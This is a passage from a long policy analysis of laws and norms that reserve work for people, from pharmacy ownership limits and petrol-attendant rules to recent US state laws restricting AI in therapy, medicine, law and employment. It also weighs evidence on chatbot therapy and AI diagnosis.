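The amount of business that went abroad depended on the product. By the early 2020s, mail-order pharmacies had about a fifth of the German market for non-prescription medicines but only about 1% of the market for prescription medicines. People often need a prescription medicine the same day, and until recently they also had to post a paper prescription. Electronic prescriptions became standard in 2024 and removed the need to post one, so the 1% share may grow.

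### Countries that changed their rules

Several European countries have loosened or tightened their rules since the 1990s. The figures in the table are rounded.

| Country | Change | Number of pharmacies | Owners afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland | Opened ownership in 1996 | Rose, mostly in and around Reykjavik | Two chains came to dominate |
| Norway | Opened ownership in 2001 | Rose from 400 to over 600 by 2007 | Three wholesalers owned most pharmacies |
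| Sweden | Ended a state monopoly in 2009 | Rose from 930 to 1,300 within about five years | A few chains owned most pharmacies |
| Hungary | Opened ownership in 2007, then required pharmacists to regain a majority stake by 2017 | Rose from 2,000 to 2,400 while ownership was open | Pharmacists regained control, at least on paper |
| Poland | From 2017, let only pharmacists open new pharmacies, with at most four each | Fell from over 13,000 to under 12,000 by 2023 | Existing chains kept their pharmacies |

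Norway had the clearest change in ownership. For about 400 years, with some exceptions for hospitals, only a trained pharmacist could own a pharmacy, and each owner had a local monopoly. From March 2001, anyone except doctors and drug manufacturers could own one. Norway had already opened its wholesale trade to competition in 1995, and wholesalers quickly bought pharmacies because owning them guaranteed customers for their medicines.

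By 2007 three wholesalers owned about 480 of Norway's 606 pharmacies. Another 47 were franchises, which carry a chain's brand without belonging to it. Pharmacists owned only 25 pharmacies in which no chain had a stake, and those 25 had 20 owners. Three national groups, each supplying its own shops, had replaced several hundred local monopolies.

Access improved for some customers. The number of pharmacies rose by about half in six years, but most of the new ones opened near existing ones. Few opened in places that had none, so families in remote areas gained little.

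The growth probably had more to do with the end of local monopolies than with the new owners. A country could let any pharmacist open a pharmacy anywhere and still keep out wholesalers. Norway changed both rules at once, so its figures cannot show the effect of either change alone. Poland's 2017 law restricted ownership, but it also limited new pharmacies by local population and by distance from existing ones, and those limits alone could have reduced the number of pharmacies.

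Sweden is a poor test of pharmacist ownership because a state company had run every pharmacy since the early 1970s. The 2009 reform replaced one owner with several, and few of them were pharmacists. Germany kept its ownership limits, but its number of pharmacies still fell from about 21,600 in 2008 to about 17,000 at the end of 2024. Ownership limits evidently do not keep small pharmacies open when costs rise or when an owner retires without a successor.

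Prices are even harder to compare. European governments cap or fix the prices of most prescription medicines, so a new owner may change who keeps the margin without changing what patients pay. The economists' estimates of what licensing costs customers come from American markets, where prices are mostly unregulated, so they are a poor guide to what pharmacy limits cost in Europe.

### Owners, chains and opioids

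If the professional rationale is right, pharmacists who own their shops should be more careful than chains when a sale is profitable but harmful. Janssen and Zhang (2023) tested something close to this in the United States in *Retail Pharmacies and Drug Diversion during the Opioid Epidemic*. They found that independent pharmacies dispensed about 39% more opioids than comparable chain pharmacies, and about 60% more OxyContin, a widely misused painkiller.

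Janssen and Zhang tested whether independent pharmacies dispensed more opioids only because their patients were sicker. They looked at pharmacies that switched between independent and chain ownership. They also looked at what happened after 2010, when OxyContin's manufacturer made the pills harder to crush and so harder to abuse. Patients in pain needed the new pills as much as the old ones, but they were less useful to people who wanted to misuse them. The researchers concluded that part of the extra dispensing at independents was going to non-medical use.

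This is the best evidence on the question, and it goes against the rationale. The likely reason, as in the forged-prescription example, is that an independent owner keeps the profit on each extra sale and has no head office watching for suspicious patterns, while a chain has a compliance department and a reputation to protect across thousands of shops.

The study does not settle the matter for North Dakota or Germany, because most American states let anyone own an independent pharmacy. Some of the owners may not have been pharmacists, and a few reckless pharmacies can raise the average for all independents. CVS, Walgreens and Walmart also agreed in 2022 to pay more than $13 billion to settle claims about their own opioid sales. Still, inspecting suspicious sales would probably do more to encourage careful dispensing than restricting who can own a pharmacy.

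### Arkansas and the pharmacy benefit managers

The newest American ownership limits have a different aim. Pharmacy benefit managers (PBMs) are companies that work between health plans and pharmacies, telling the pharmacy what a patient's insurance covers and deciding how much to pay it for the medicine. Some PBMs also own pharmacies. CVS Health, for example, owns both the drugstore chain and the PBM Caremark.

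A pharmacy benefit manager (PBM) that owns pharmacies has a reason to underpay for medicines. Suppose it pays pharmacies $50 for a medicine that costs each of them $52. An independent pharmacy loses $2 on each sale. A pharmacy that the PBM owns also loses $2, but the PBM has saved the same $2, so their parent company loses nothing.

In April 2025 Arkansas passed Act 624, which bars pharmacy benefit managers (PBMs) from holding pharmacy permits, directly or indirectly. The Act does not require pharmacies to be owned by pharmacists, so a supermarket could keep its pharmacies as long as it did not own a PBM.

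The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas blocked the law in July 2025, five months before it was due to take effect, in *Express Scripts, Inc., et al. v. Rodney Richmond, et al.* Judge Brian Miller gave two main reasons. First, the law probably violated the Commerce Clause of the US Constitution, which courts read as forbidding states to discriminate against out-of-state businesses without good cause. The Act's first section gave its aim as stopping tactics that had "driven locally-operated pharmacies out of business", and Miller took this as an admission that the state was protecting local firms. He also thought Arkansas could have relied on its existing laws, one of which required PBMs to pay pharmacies at least what the pharmacies had paid for a medicine. Second, the law probably conflicted with TRICARE, the federal health insurance programme for members of the armed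 forces, which already had contracts with some of the PBMs.

Miller rejected most of the other challenges. He thought the law was unlikely to conflict with Medicare or the federal rules on employers' health plans, because it regulated who could hold a pharmacy licence, which states have traditionally decided. He also thought the law was unlikely to be an unconstitutional taking of the companies' property. The judgment therefore threatens ownership limits much less than the result suggests. The 1973 decision on North Dakota concerned due process, not trade between states, so Miller did not have to disagree with it.

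Tennessee tried to learn from this. Its FAIR Rx Act, which the governor signed on 22 May 2026, exempts military and federal contracts and leaves out any statement about protecting local pharmacies, according to Mintz's *State Regulation of PBMs Subject to Robust Legal Challenges* (2026). The ban covers ownership interests above 5% (Mintz, 2026). It takes effect on 1 July 2028, according to both Mintz (2026) and Bloomberg Government's *Tennessee Pharmacy Law Aims to Avoid Arkansas’ Fate in Court* (2026). Caremark, Express Scripts and the PBMs' trade association have each sued to stop it.

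Both sides in Tennessee had money at stake. The bill's sponsor in the state senate was a pharmacist and a member of NCPA, the trade association for independent pharmacies, according to the association's own article, *Tennessee bill targets PBMs' ownership of pharmacies* (2026). NCPA (2026) also reported that PBMs and their allies had spent more than $7 million opposing the bill and hired over 60 more lobbyists. *Tennessee becomes 2nd state to ban PBMs from owning pharmacies*, from Becker's Hospital Review, reported CVS's warning that it might have to close all 134 of its Tennessee pharmacies, but gives an earlier deadline of January 2027.

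More than half a dozen states considered similar laws in the year to March 2026, according to the Altoona Mirror's *States target PBM pharmacy ownership* (2026). Quarles' *State Legislative Trends Restricting PBM Ownership of Pharmacies* describes bills in Arizona and Oklahoma that would let some pharmacies keep limited permits for rare-disease medicines, because a patient may have only one pharmacy that stocks the treatment. Tennessee was only the second state to pass a ban when its governor signed the law, and the Arkansas appeal was still before the federal appeals court in July.

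Opponents say that these laws will raise costs and make some medicines harder to get. In AJMC's *New PBM Laws Seek to Protect Independent Pharmacies but Could Raise Costs* (2025), regulatory consultant Terry Talbott pointed out that the Arkansas ban would also apply to pharmacies that serve nursing homes and mental health patients. Alan Pannier, an executive at a mid-size PBM, said in the same article that state rules on PBMs add administrative costs and can stifle competition. He has an obvious interest, but nobody can check his prediction yet because neither ban is in force.

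CVS may separate its drugstores from Caremark anyway. Steinzor (2026) reports in *CVS Health to Split Retail Pharmacy From Aetna, Caremark by 2028* that CVS plans to move about 9,000 drugstores into a new company by the first half of 2028, leaving Caremark with the insurance business. That would give Tennessee most of what it wants from CVS's drugstores shortly before the state's deadline. The pharmacists would still be employees of a company with outside shareholders.

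The Arkansas ruling also matters for limits on AI. A state that reserved a task for people would exclude in-state and out-of-state AI companies alike, so it would have a better answer to the charge of discrimination than Arkansas had. But if legislators said they wanted to protect local workers from Californian technology firms, they could give a judge the same kind of evidence that Miller found in Act 624.

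### Ownership and tasks

The ownership rule allows pharmacists to use machines, and many German pharmacies already have robots that fetch boxes from the storeroom. Separate rules require a pharmacist to supervise dispensing, and they would apply no matter who owned the pharmacy.

Owning the shop protects the owner's own tasks. Suppose an AI system could advise patients on their medicines and would save a pharmacy $15,000 a year after its own cost. The pharmacist who owns the shop enjoys giving that advice and values doing so at $20,000 a year, so she keeps the task and is $5,000 better off by her own reckoning. If she worked for a chain instead, the chain would count only the $15,000 and buy the system, unless she thought to offer a pay cut and the chain agreed. Ownership prevents this failure, which troubled the illustrator whose studio gave her drawing work to AI, because the person who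 would lose the task is also the one who would save the money.

An employee in the owner's shop gets no such protection. If he values advising patients at $20,000 too, the owner has the same reason as a chain to give the work to AI. She might be kinder about it because she has done the job herself, but the law does not require her to be. Germany has roughly 13,000 pharmacy owners and more than 140,000 pharmacy employees, so only about one in twelve people working in its pharmacies is an owner.

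Competition can also weaken the owner's protection. If other pharmacies automate their advice and cut their prices, she has to match those prices out of her own income, which she may not be able to afford if she has debts. Germany's fixed prices for prescription medicines reduce this pressure because rivals cannot undercut her on them. A country that copied the ownership rule without the price rule would give pharmacists less protection than it seemed to.

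How much Norway's pharmacists lost in 2001 depends on which part of the job mattered to them. The number of owner-run pharmacies fell from hundreds to 25, so the chance to run one nearly disappeared, and a pharmacist who had hoped to take over the shop in her home town lost that prospect for good. But the total number of pharmacies grew by half, and each needed pharmacists, so those who wanted to advise patients probably found it easier to get a job.

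Nobody seems to have measured how pharmacists' satisfaction changed when a country removed or restored an ownership limit. Surveys of American pharmacists have generally found those in independent pharmacies more satisfied than those in chains, as one would expect from Hackman and Oldham's emphasis on autonomy. But people who dislike working for large companies may choose independent pharmacies, and owners may be satisfied when their staff are not. Surveying the same Norwegian pharmacists before and after 2001 would have been a better test, and following Polish pharmacists who opened their own pharmacies after 2017 still would be.

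It is also unclear how many pharmacists want to be owners. German owners often struggle to find a successor when they retire, even though the law keeps chains from bidding against younger pharmacists. Some younger pharmacists presumably like the work but not the debt, paperwork and night shifts of ownership.

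## Laws that reserve tasks for people

Before 2025, few governments wrote rules with AI in mind that reserved work for humans, but governments have long reserved work for particular groups to keep out machines or other people.

### Handlooms and small workshops

India's Handlooms (Reservation of Articles for Production) Act of 1985 is one of the closest precedents for a law against automation. It lets the government list textile articles that only handlooms may produce. The first list had 22 entries, including certain kinds of sari, towel and bedsheet. Handloom weavers had been losing trade to power looms, and the government wanted to protect the livelihoods of millions of mostly rural families. Anyone who wove a listed article on a power loom faced up to six months in prison, a fine of up to 5,000 rupees per loom, or both. India's Supreme Court upheld the Act in 1993, but the government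 later cut the list to 11 articles.

The number of handloom workers fell anyway, from about 6.7 million in the late 1980s to 3.5 million in 2019–20, according to government censuses. In the later census, about two-thirds of weaving households earned less than 5,000 rupees a month, or roughly $70. The number might have fallen faster without the Act, but nobody has a good estimate. The Act could not make customers buy saris, and it was hard to enforce. Power looms were spread across many small sheds, and the list defined articles by details such as fibre and border, so a power-loom weaver could legally copy a silk sari in polyester.

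Around 2013 the textile ministry considered counting a loom as a handloom if at least one step in the weaving needed human effort. Weavers' groups objected that factories could then run power looms with a token worker beside them, and the old definition stayed. Any law that lets machines help workers but not replace them will raise the same question of how much of the work a person has to do.

India also reserved products for small firms. From 1967, only firms whose machinery was worth less than a set amount could start making the goods on a government list, which had more than 1,000 entries at its peak. The aim was to create jobs, on the theory that small workshops use more labour. Martin, Nataraj and Harrison (2017), in *In with the Big, Out with the Small*, studied what happened as the government took products off the list, mostly between 1997 and 2008. Employment and wages grew faster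 in the districts that had made more of the reserved products. Newer and larger firms did the hiring, while many small, older firms shrank.

The policy had therefore probably reduced employment overall. A workshop at the ceiling could not buy another machine without losing the right to make its product, so successful firms stayed small. This is a reason to be wary of capping the AI a firm may install, but we can't infer from it what would happen if a government lifted a ban on AI, because the firms that grew in India needed workers to grow, and a firm that replaces its staff with software may not.

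### Blind masseurs in South Korea

South Korea allows only blind people to become licensed masseurs. Sighted people who give massages for pay risk prison or a fine. In 2006 the Constitutional Court struck down the rule, then a ministry regulation, by seven votes to one, because it took away sighted people's freedom to choose their occupation. Blind masseurs protested, and within months the National Assembly wrote the same rule into a statute. The court upheld the statute in 2008 by six votes to three and has upheld it again since.

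The majority judges reasoned that blind people had hardly any other occupation open to them, while sighted people had many. Massage gave blind people a living and a part in working life. This reasoning had little to do with customers' safety. The Korean rule is therefore a rare example of a law that openly reserves work for the good of the workers, and its defenders do not have to show that blind masseurs are better at massage.

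The argument does not extend easily to teachers or therapists, who could usually find other work as long as AI has taken over only some occupations. It would become stronger if AI took over most occupations.

Korea's law reserving massage work for blind people has a clear purpose and the support of the courts, but it has not kept sighted people out. In 2008, sighted people working illegally far outnumbered the roughly 7,000 licensed masseurs. The law also does not restrict machines, and Korean households buy large numbers of massage chairs.

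### Petrol attendants

New Jersey has banned drivers from filling their own cars since 1949. The stated reason was safety, mainly the risk of fire. The owner of a station that breaks the rule faces a fine of $50 to $250 for a first offence and up to $500 after that. Oregon had a similar ban from 1951 to 2023.

Johnson and Romeo (2000), in *The Impact of Self-Service Bans in the Retail Gasoline Market*, estimated that the two bans raised stations' margins by a few cents a gallon. The economist Vitor Melo later found a similar effect in the rural Oregon counties that allowed self-service first, a fall of about four cents a gallon. Basker, Foster and Klimek (2017), in *Customer-Employee Substitution*, found that self-service stations employed about a quarter fewer attendants per pump.

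These figures allow a rough estimate of what the ban costs per job saved. Suppose a station sells 1.2 million gallons a year and has four attendants. At four cents a gallon, its customers pay $48,000 a year for the ban, which keeps about one of the attendants employed. A driver who buys 600 gallons a year pays $24 and gets to stay in the car, which some drivers value.

The ban has lasted partly because it costs each driver so little. It began as a safety measure, but the safety argument weakened decades ago, because drivers in nearly every other state were filling their own tanks without many fires. The ban may now survive as a custom that people like. In a 2022 Rutgers University poll, 73% of New Jersey residents said they would rather have someone else pump their petrol.

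When Oregon ended its ban on self-service fuel, it still required stations in the more populous counties to staff at least half of their open pumps and charge the same price at all of them. This preserves some attendants' jobs and lets customers choose, but drivers who serve themselves help pay for attendants they don't use.

### Therapy

In August 2025, Illinois passed the first American law to reserve therapy for people. The Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act bars any person or company from offering therapy in the state, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may not let AI communicate therapeutically with clients, make treatment decisions by itself or detect emotions. They may use AI to draft a treatment plan if they review and approve it.

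Therapists may still use AI for scheduling, billing, notes and records, as long as they take responsibility for the result. If they use it to record or transcribe a session, the client must consent in writing. The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation enforces the Act, with fines of up to $10,000 for each violation. The Act does not cover religious counselling, peer support or self-help material.

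By August 2026 Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont had adopted similar laws, according to *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots* (So, 2026). California came close to joining them with SB 903, which Senator Steve Padilla introduced in January 2026. CalMatters' *SB 903* (2026) collects the official summaries of each version. The first, like the Illinois Act, would have barred anyone from offering therapy unless a licensed professional conducted it. A later one covered only licensed professionals and would have banned them from letting AI make independent treatment decisions or detect emotions.

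The final version allowed AI to do both if a professional reviewed and approved the result. It also required approval when AI screened people or decided how urgently they needed care, as Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) explain in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*. Companies could not have offered psychotherapy through companion chatbots, which people talk to for company. Licensing boards would have enforced the rules instead of the Department of Consumer Affairs. The first version would have let the department impose civil penalties.

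The bill passed the Assembly by 74 votes to 1 and the Senate by 40 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), a commentary on the veto messages, reports that he thought the restrictions were too broad and objected especially to requiring a professional's approval for routine screening. He invited legislators to try again with a narrower bill.

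California law already requires a licence to practise or advertise professional counselling, and it forbids an AI product to imply that a licensed professional is providing its advice, according to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Each use of a forbidden title counts as a separate violation, and a licensing board can seek a court order to stop it (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026). The law is much less clear about a chatbot that discusses depression without calling itself a therapist.

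### Medicine, teaching and law

On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1979, which reserves medical tasks for people more directly. Health providers may not let AI independently perform any function that state law reserves for a licensed professional, or advise unlicensed staff to perform one. Without the ban on such advice, a clinic could hire a cheaper, untrained person to carry out whatever the software recommended. Doctors and nurses can still use AI to help decide on a diagnosis or treatment, but Tobey and colleagues note that the law requires them to retain their independent judgment.

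Newsom vetoed a companion bill, AB 2575, that would have protected clinicians who overrode the software from retaliation by their employers. It would also have stopped AI developers and hospitals from defending a lawsuit by blaming the clinician for not overriding the software. Nonalgorithmic reports that he objected to having the state's Labor Commissioner rule on clinical standards, which he said were outside the office's expertise. California's doctors and nurses therefore have a right to exercise judgment but no new protection if their employer dislikes the result. A nurse who expects trouble for disagreeing with the software may soon do little more than approve its output.

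California has simpler rules for teaching. A 2024 law, AB 2370, requires the instructor of record in a community college course to be a person who meets the state's minimum qualifications, and AB 2148 applies the idea of a human teacher to schools. Staff records are enough to check compliance, though AB 2370 does not set a fine of its own. Requiring the teacher to be a person does not by itself restrict the tools she uses.

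In 2026, California also restricted lawyers' use of AI. *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026), a news item based on the governor's announcement, describes a new law that bars lawyers from handing core legal work, such as drafting briefs, to AI. The State Bar investigates lawyers who break professional rules, and the worst offenders can lose their licence. Lawyers can presumably still use AI for supporting tasks such as searching for cases, but the ban will be hard to enforce. If a lawyer asks AI for a draft and then rewrites every paragraph, a disciplinary panel would have to decide whether she delegated the drafting.

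These laws protect different parts of a job. The Illinois law reserves the conversation and the treatment decisions for the therapist and lets AI do much of the paperwork. Many therapists would probably have divided the work the same way, since Ghia and colleagues found that people most want to give AI the tasks they find pointless. The natural-person rule requires a human teacher but lets AI do the tasks that may have made the job worthwhile. The rule on briefs reserves one task for lawyers, whether or not they enjoy it.

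### Dismissal by software

SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", is the best-known California law of 2026 on AI and jobs. It limits how employers use software to manage workers, but does not reserve any work for people. An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If the employer relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision with other relevant information, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Unions sponsored the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition. The opposition centred on definitions the Chamber considered too broad, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

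SB 947 does not stop a studio from replacing its illustrator with an image generator if a manager makes the decision. The law would apply if software ranked the illustrators by output and dismissed the slowest, even if the studio then hired another person. A companion law, SB 951, requires employers to disclose when AI wholly or substantially caused a mass layoff, relocation or closure that they already have to announce in advance. It does not prevent layoffs either, but the disclosures could be better evidence than payroll records of how often AI replaces people. Firms that only stop hiring beginners would not have to report anything.

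Unions backed nine AI bills in California that year, and Newsom signed seven, as Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*. The two he vetoed concerned health care workers.

### Safety as the reason

Legislators defend nearly all of these laws as protection for clients. The Board of Behavioral Sciences says SB 903 is meant to ensure that people seeking therapy get it from licensed professionals, not from unqualified providers such as AI systems. The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 903* (2026), an analysis for legislators, cites chatbots that claimed to be licensed doctors and psychologists. The bill has also been linked to lawsuits alleging that chatbots worsened users' mental health, in some cases leading to suicide.

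Workers' interests also came up in the campaigns for these laws, but mainly as a concern about jobs. According to So, Padilla also wanted to keep AI from replacing professionals, and the bill's sponsors were three professional associations and a health workers' union. When the Illinois regulator announced that state's law, it mentioned protecting both patients and the jobs of behavioural health providers. Neither campaign relied on the argument that therapists would lose a calling.

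A law justified by safety concerns is open to challenge if the technology becomes safer. *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, lists clinicians' complaints about chatbots, including wrong treatment recommendations, poor privacy and an inability to notice cues such as tone and eye contact. Engineers may be able to fix all of these, but the Illinois law would block one of the fixes because it forbids therapists to use AI that detects emotions.

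The head of the California Psychological Association gave two further reasons in the same release, accountability and human connection. Unlike a therapist, a chatbot that harms a client has no licence to lose. This concern applies however accurate the chatbot is, but a legislature could address much of it by making the company liable and requiring it to carry insurance. Clients who value human connection can choose a human therapist without a ban. A ban is needed for clients who would choose a chatbot and regret it, or whose insurer would choose it for them.

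If a large trial in 2030 found that a chatbot missed two suicidal crises in every 1,000 clients and licensed therapists missed five, the stated purpose of the Illinois law would favour allowing the chatbot to provide therapy. A therapist who wanted to keep the law would need a new reason, perhaps that her work gives her life meaning, and the legislature never accepted that reason.

A law that reserves therapy for people might stay even if new evidence favours chatbots. American courts usually uphold economic regulation if a legislature could reasonably have thought it useful, as the Supreme Court did with North Dakota's pharmacies, so a court is unlikely to strike the law down because of that evidence. Legislators could repeal it, but they may prefer to spend their effort elsewhere. New Jersey's ban on self-service petrol has remained for decades after the reason for it disappeared. But that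 ban costs a driver perhaps $24 a year, and a ban on therapy or diagnosis by AI could cost a patient much more, so opponents of an AI ban would have stronger reasons to fight it.

### What clients lose when therapists are scarce

Nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers, according to Padilla's office, which cited the shortage as a reason people were turning to chatbots. TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, cited the same shortage in opposing SB 903, arguing that the bill would put a "clinician bottleneck" in front of screening tools that help patients get care sooner. TechNet's members sell such tools, but Newsom raised a similar objection to requiring approval for routine screening.

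In the federal government's 2023 National Survey on Drug Use and Health, about 59 million American adults had a mental illness in the past year, and only a little over half of them received any treatment. Some of the rest did not want treatment, and some would have recovered without it.

Evidence that AI could help people with mental health problems is promising but limited. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) gave 106 adults access to a chatbot called Therabot for four weeks and put 104 others on a waiting list. Symptoms fell by about half among the depressed users, much more than among those waiting. But the researchers monitored the conversations and could step in, and they compared the chatbot only with a waiting list, which is an easy standard to beat, and not with a therapist.

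For a client who would otherwise get no treatment, though, a chatbot should be compared with the waiting list. Suppose 1,000 people in a district have depression and its therapists can see 400 of them. Suppose also that 50% of people who see a therapist recover within a few months, compared with 35% of those who use a chatbot and 20% of those who get no treatment. The table compares three outcomes.

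| | See a therapist | Use a chatbot | Get no treatment | Recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI therapy banned | 400 | 0 | 600 | 320 |
| Chatbots serve only people without a therapist | 400 | 600 | 0 | 410 |
| Chatbots also take half of the therapists' clients | 200 | 800 | 0 | 380 |

Even if chatbots took over half of the therapists' work and did it worse, 60 more people would recover than under the ban. The ban would lead to more recoveries only if fewer than about 28% of chatbot users recovered. But the number of recoveries is an incomplete measure, because several people feeling better does not make up for a suicide that a therapist would have prevented. If chatbots caused even a few deaths, a legislature could reasonably prefer the ban.

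Ideally, chatbots would treat only the people therapists cannot see, and every therapist would still have a full list of clients. A law could aim for this by allowing AI therapy only for people on a waiting list, much as Oregon kept attendants at half of the pumps. But insurers might then let waiting lists grow. As with reserving diagnosis for doctors, banning AI therapy where therapists are scarce would harm clients considerably while protecting few jobs.

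In law, the unmet need is greater still. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, reported in *The Justice Gap* (2022) that low-income Americans got no help or not enough help with 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. California's new law restricts lawyers, so people who cannot afford one may still ask a chatbot. The cost falls on paying clients. If a brief takes a lawyer ten hours at $400 an hour, the client pays $4,000. If AI could write the draft and the lawyer needed three hours to check it, the client would pay about $1,200, so the rule would cost that client $2,800. The rule may also protect some clients from briefs that cite nonexistent cases, which courts have punished many times.

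### Diagnosis, and whether simulated cases count

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) offers evidence of what patients could lose if the law reserves diagnosis for people. It describes a study, published in Science, in which an AI system called MAI-DxO and generalist physicians diagnosed simulated cases. Each could ask questions and order tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the AI was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the physicians, who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the AI was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

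If a doctor diagnosed 100 such emergency patients without AI, about 33 more of them would get the wrong diagnosis than if the AI diagnosed them. But California's AB 1979 lets the doctor use AI, so the number of extra wrong diagnoses under the law depends on what she does when she and the AI disagree.

If she always accepts its answer, she gets 80 cases right, and the law's only effect on patients is that they pay her fee and wait to see her. But she is then much like the students who only approved ChatGPT's stories, and diagnosis may stop feeling like her own work. If she always trusts herself, she gets 47 right. If she overrides the AI in 20 cases, and it was right in 12 of them while she is right in the other eight, she gets 76 right, four fewer than the AI alone. Overriding helps patients only if she is right more often than the AI in the cases she picks.

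Doctors gained almost nothing from AI help in an earlier experiment with a much weaker model. Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 for written cases. Those with access scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The doctors with access may have gained so little because they used it like a search engine, and better training might change that.

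Critics of these studies usually reply that simulated cases differ from real care. In a simulated case, someone has already described the patient's complaint clearly, and there is an answer to find. In a real emergency department, a patient may be confused, drunk or frightened, may leave out the important symptom, and may have two illnesses or none. The doctor has to examine the patient, decide what to treat before the tests come back, and persuade the patient to stay. In the hard cases, the physicians also worked without the specialists they would normally consult, and the Journal chooses cases partly for being unusual, which favours a system trained on descriptions of rare diseases.

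These are good reasons to doubt that the gap would be 47 points, or even 33, on a hospital ward. But the gap was still large in the more typical emergency cases, which answers the complaint about rare diseases. The reply supports keeping a person to examine the patient, explain the choices and notice that something is wrong, but it gives less support to reserving the step the study tested, which was naming the disease once the findings are in.

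Evidence from clinics supports doctors working with AI, which these laws allow. OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, reported in 2025 on nearly 40,000 patient visits. Clinicians with an AI tool that warned them of possible mistakes made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it, according to doctors who reviewed the records. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to say they had recovered. OpenAI made the model behind the tool, so it had an interest in the result, and the study had no group treated by AI alone. AB 1979 bars Californian clinics from treating patients that way, so evidence on whether the law still protects patients would have to come from elsewhere.

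## Voluntary codes, human-made labels and union contracts

Limits on AI do not always need a law. Even if no statute stops a studio from replacing an illustrator with software, the studio might keep her because its customers pay more for human drawings, because artists and agents would stop working with it if it replaced her, or because it has signed a union contract that an arbitrator or a court will enforce.

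To protect her job, any of these pressures has to cost the studio more than the software saves. If she earns $60,000 a year and the AI costs $10,000, replacing her saves $50,000 a year. If readers pay $2 more for a book with human drawings, the studio has to sell them 25,000 copies a year to make up the difference. If a contract fines the studio for replacing her and the union detects half of all breaches, the fine has to exceed $100,000 for each year of the breach.

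Disapproval of AI use is harder to value in money, but it does change behaviour. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 remote workers in the United States to sort images with the help of AI recommendations, and told them that an evaluator's feedback could win them a longer contract. Workers followed the recommendations less often when the evaluator could see how much they relied on AI, and they did the job worse as a result. They were protecting their own image rather than other people's jobs. The experiment also suggests that disapproval is a weak basis for a norm, because people can use AI freely when nobody is watching.

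Actors have tried shunning on a larger scale. In September 2025 a London company presented Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress, and said talent agencies were interested in signing her. SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, condemned the idea, and a senior agent at the agency WME said his firm represented humans. This kind of pressure works best in a small industry whose members depend on working with each other again.

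### What the public objects to

Some people object to AI because it does a job badly, and they will presumably stop objecting once it does the job well. Others think that using it for certain work is wrong however good it gets. A voluntary limit on AI can last only if there are people who hold the second view.

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School tried to measure both objections in *Performance or Principle* (2025). They asked 2,357 American adults to rate ten occupations each from a list of 940. For each occupation, people said whether AI should assist or replace workers, first given what AI can do now, and then imagining AI that did the job better than people at a much lower cost. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, a majority supported automation in 30% of occupations with current AI and in 58% with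 the imagined AI.

People also rated their agreement with seven statements, such as that learning of AI's use in the job would feel like a betrayal. Friis and Riley averaged the answers into a moral repugnance score from 1 to 7. They called an occupation morally off limits if its average was statistically significantly above the midpoint of 4. About 12% of occupations, or roughly 110, met this criterion. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) reproduces the highest and lowest scores.

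| Highest scores | | Lowest scores | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | File clerks | 2.17 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| Administrative law judges | 5.62 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Athletes | 5.52 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |

The 12% is a rough figure because only about 25 people rated each occupation. If their ratings typically differed from the average by 1.8 points, an occupation would need an average of about 4.7 to count as off limits, so the figure probably excludes some jobs that most people would protect. In nearly a third of occupations, those in neither the 58% nor the 12%, most people did not support automation but had no clear moral objection to it.

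The bigger difficulty for a limit based on meaning is that the list reflects what the public cares about. Jacobs found that workers' attachment to their jobs is spread fairly evenly across occupations, while public objections cluster around care, worship and judgment. This kind of norm therefore offers little help to a lorry driver who loves his job. Friis and Riley also found that the occupations people want to shield tend to pay more and to employ disproportionately White and female workers.

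*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* found that American news headlines from 2018 to 2024 treated AI as a moral issue about as much as they did vaccines and genetically modified food, with surges after the launches of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E. In representative surveys, though, few people opposed AI outright. Most of those who did said they would not change their minds even if it proved beneficial. Michael Inzlicht, whose laboratory ran the study, wrote in *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, his introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello (2026), that these opponents are a minority "despite how loud they are".

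Objections to AI may depend both on the job and on a person's general attitude to AI. Friis and Riley found much stronger objections to AI doing the work of clergy than that of file clerks. The headline study found that one general attitude best explained people's views of very different uses of AI. Both findings can be true, although they seem to conflict, because almost everyone may object more to AI priests than to AI file clerks, while the same few people object most to both.

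A committed minority of customers would be enough to keep some human illustrators in work, because those customers can buy from the studios that employ them. A voluntary limit across a whole industry would need the other customers too. The minority does act on its views. In a later grading task where AI would have helped, participants who scored one standard deviation higher on moralization used it 42% less.

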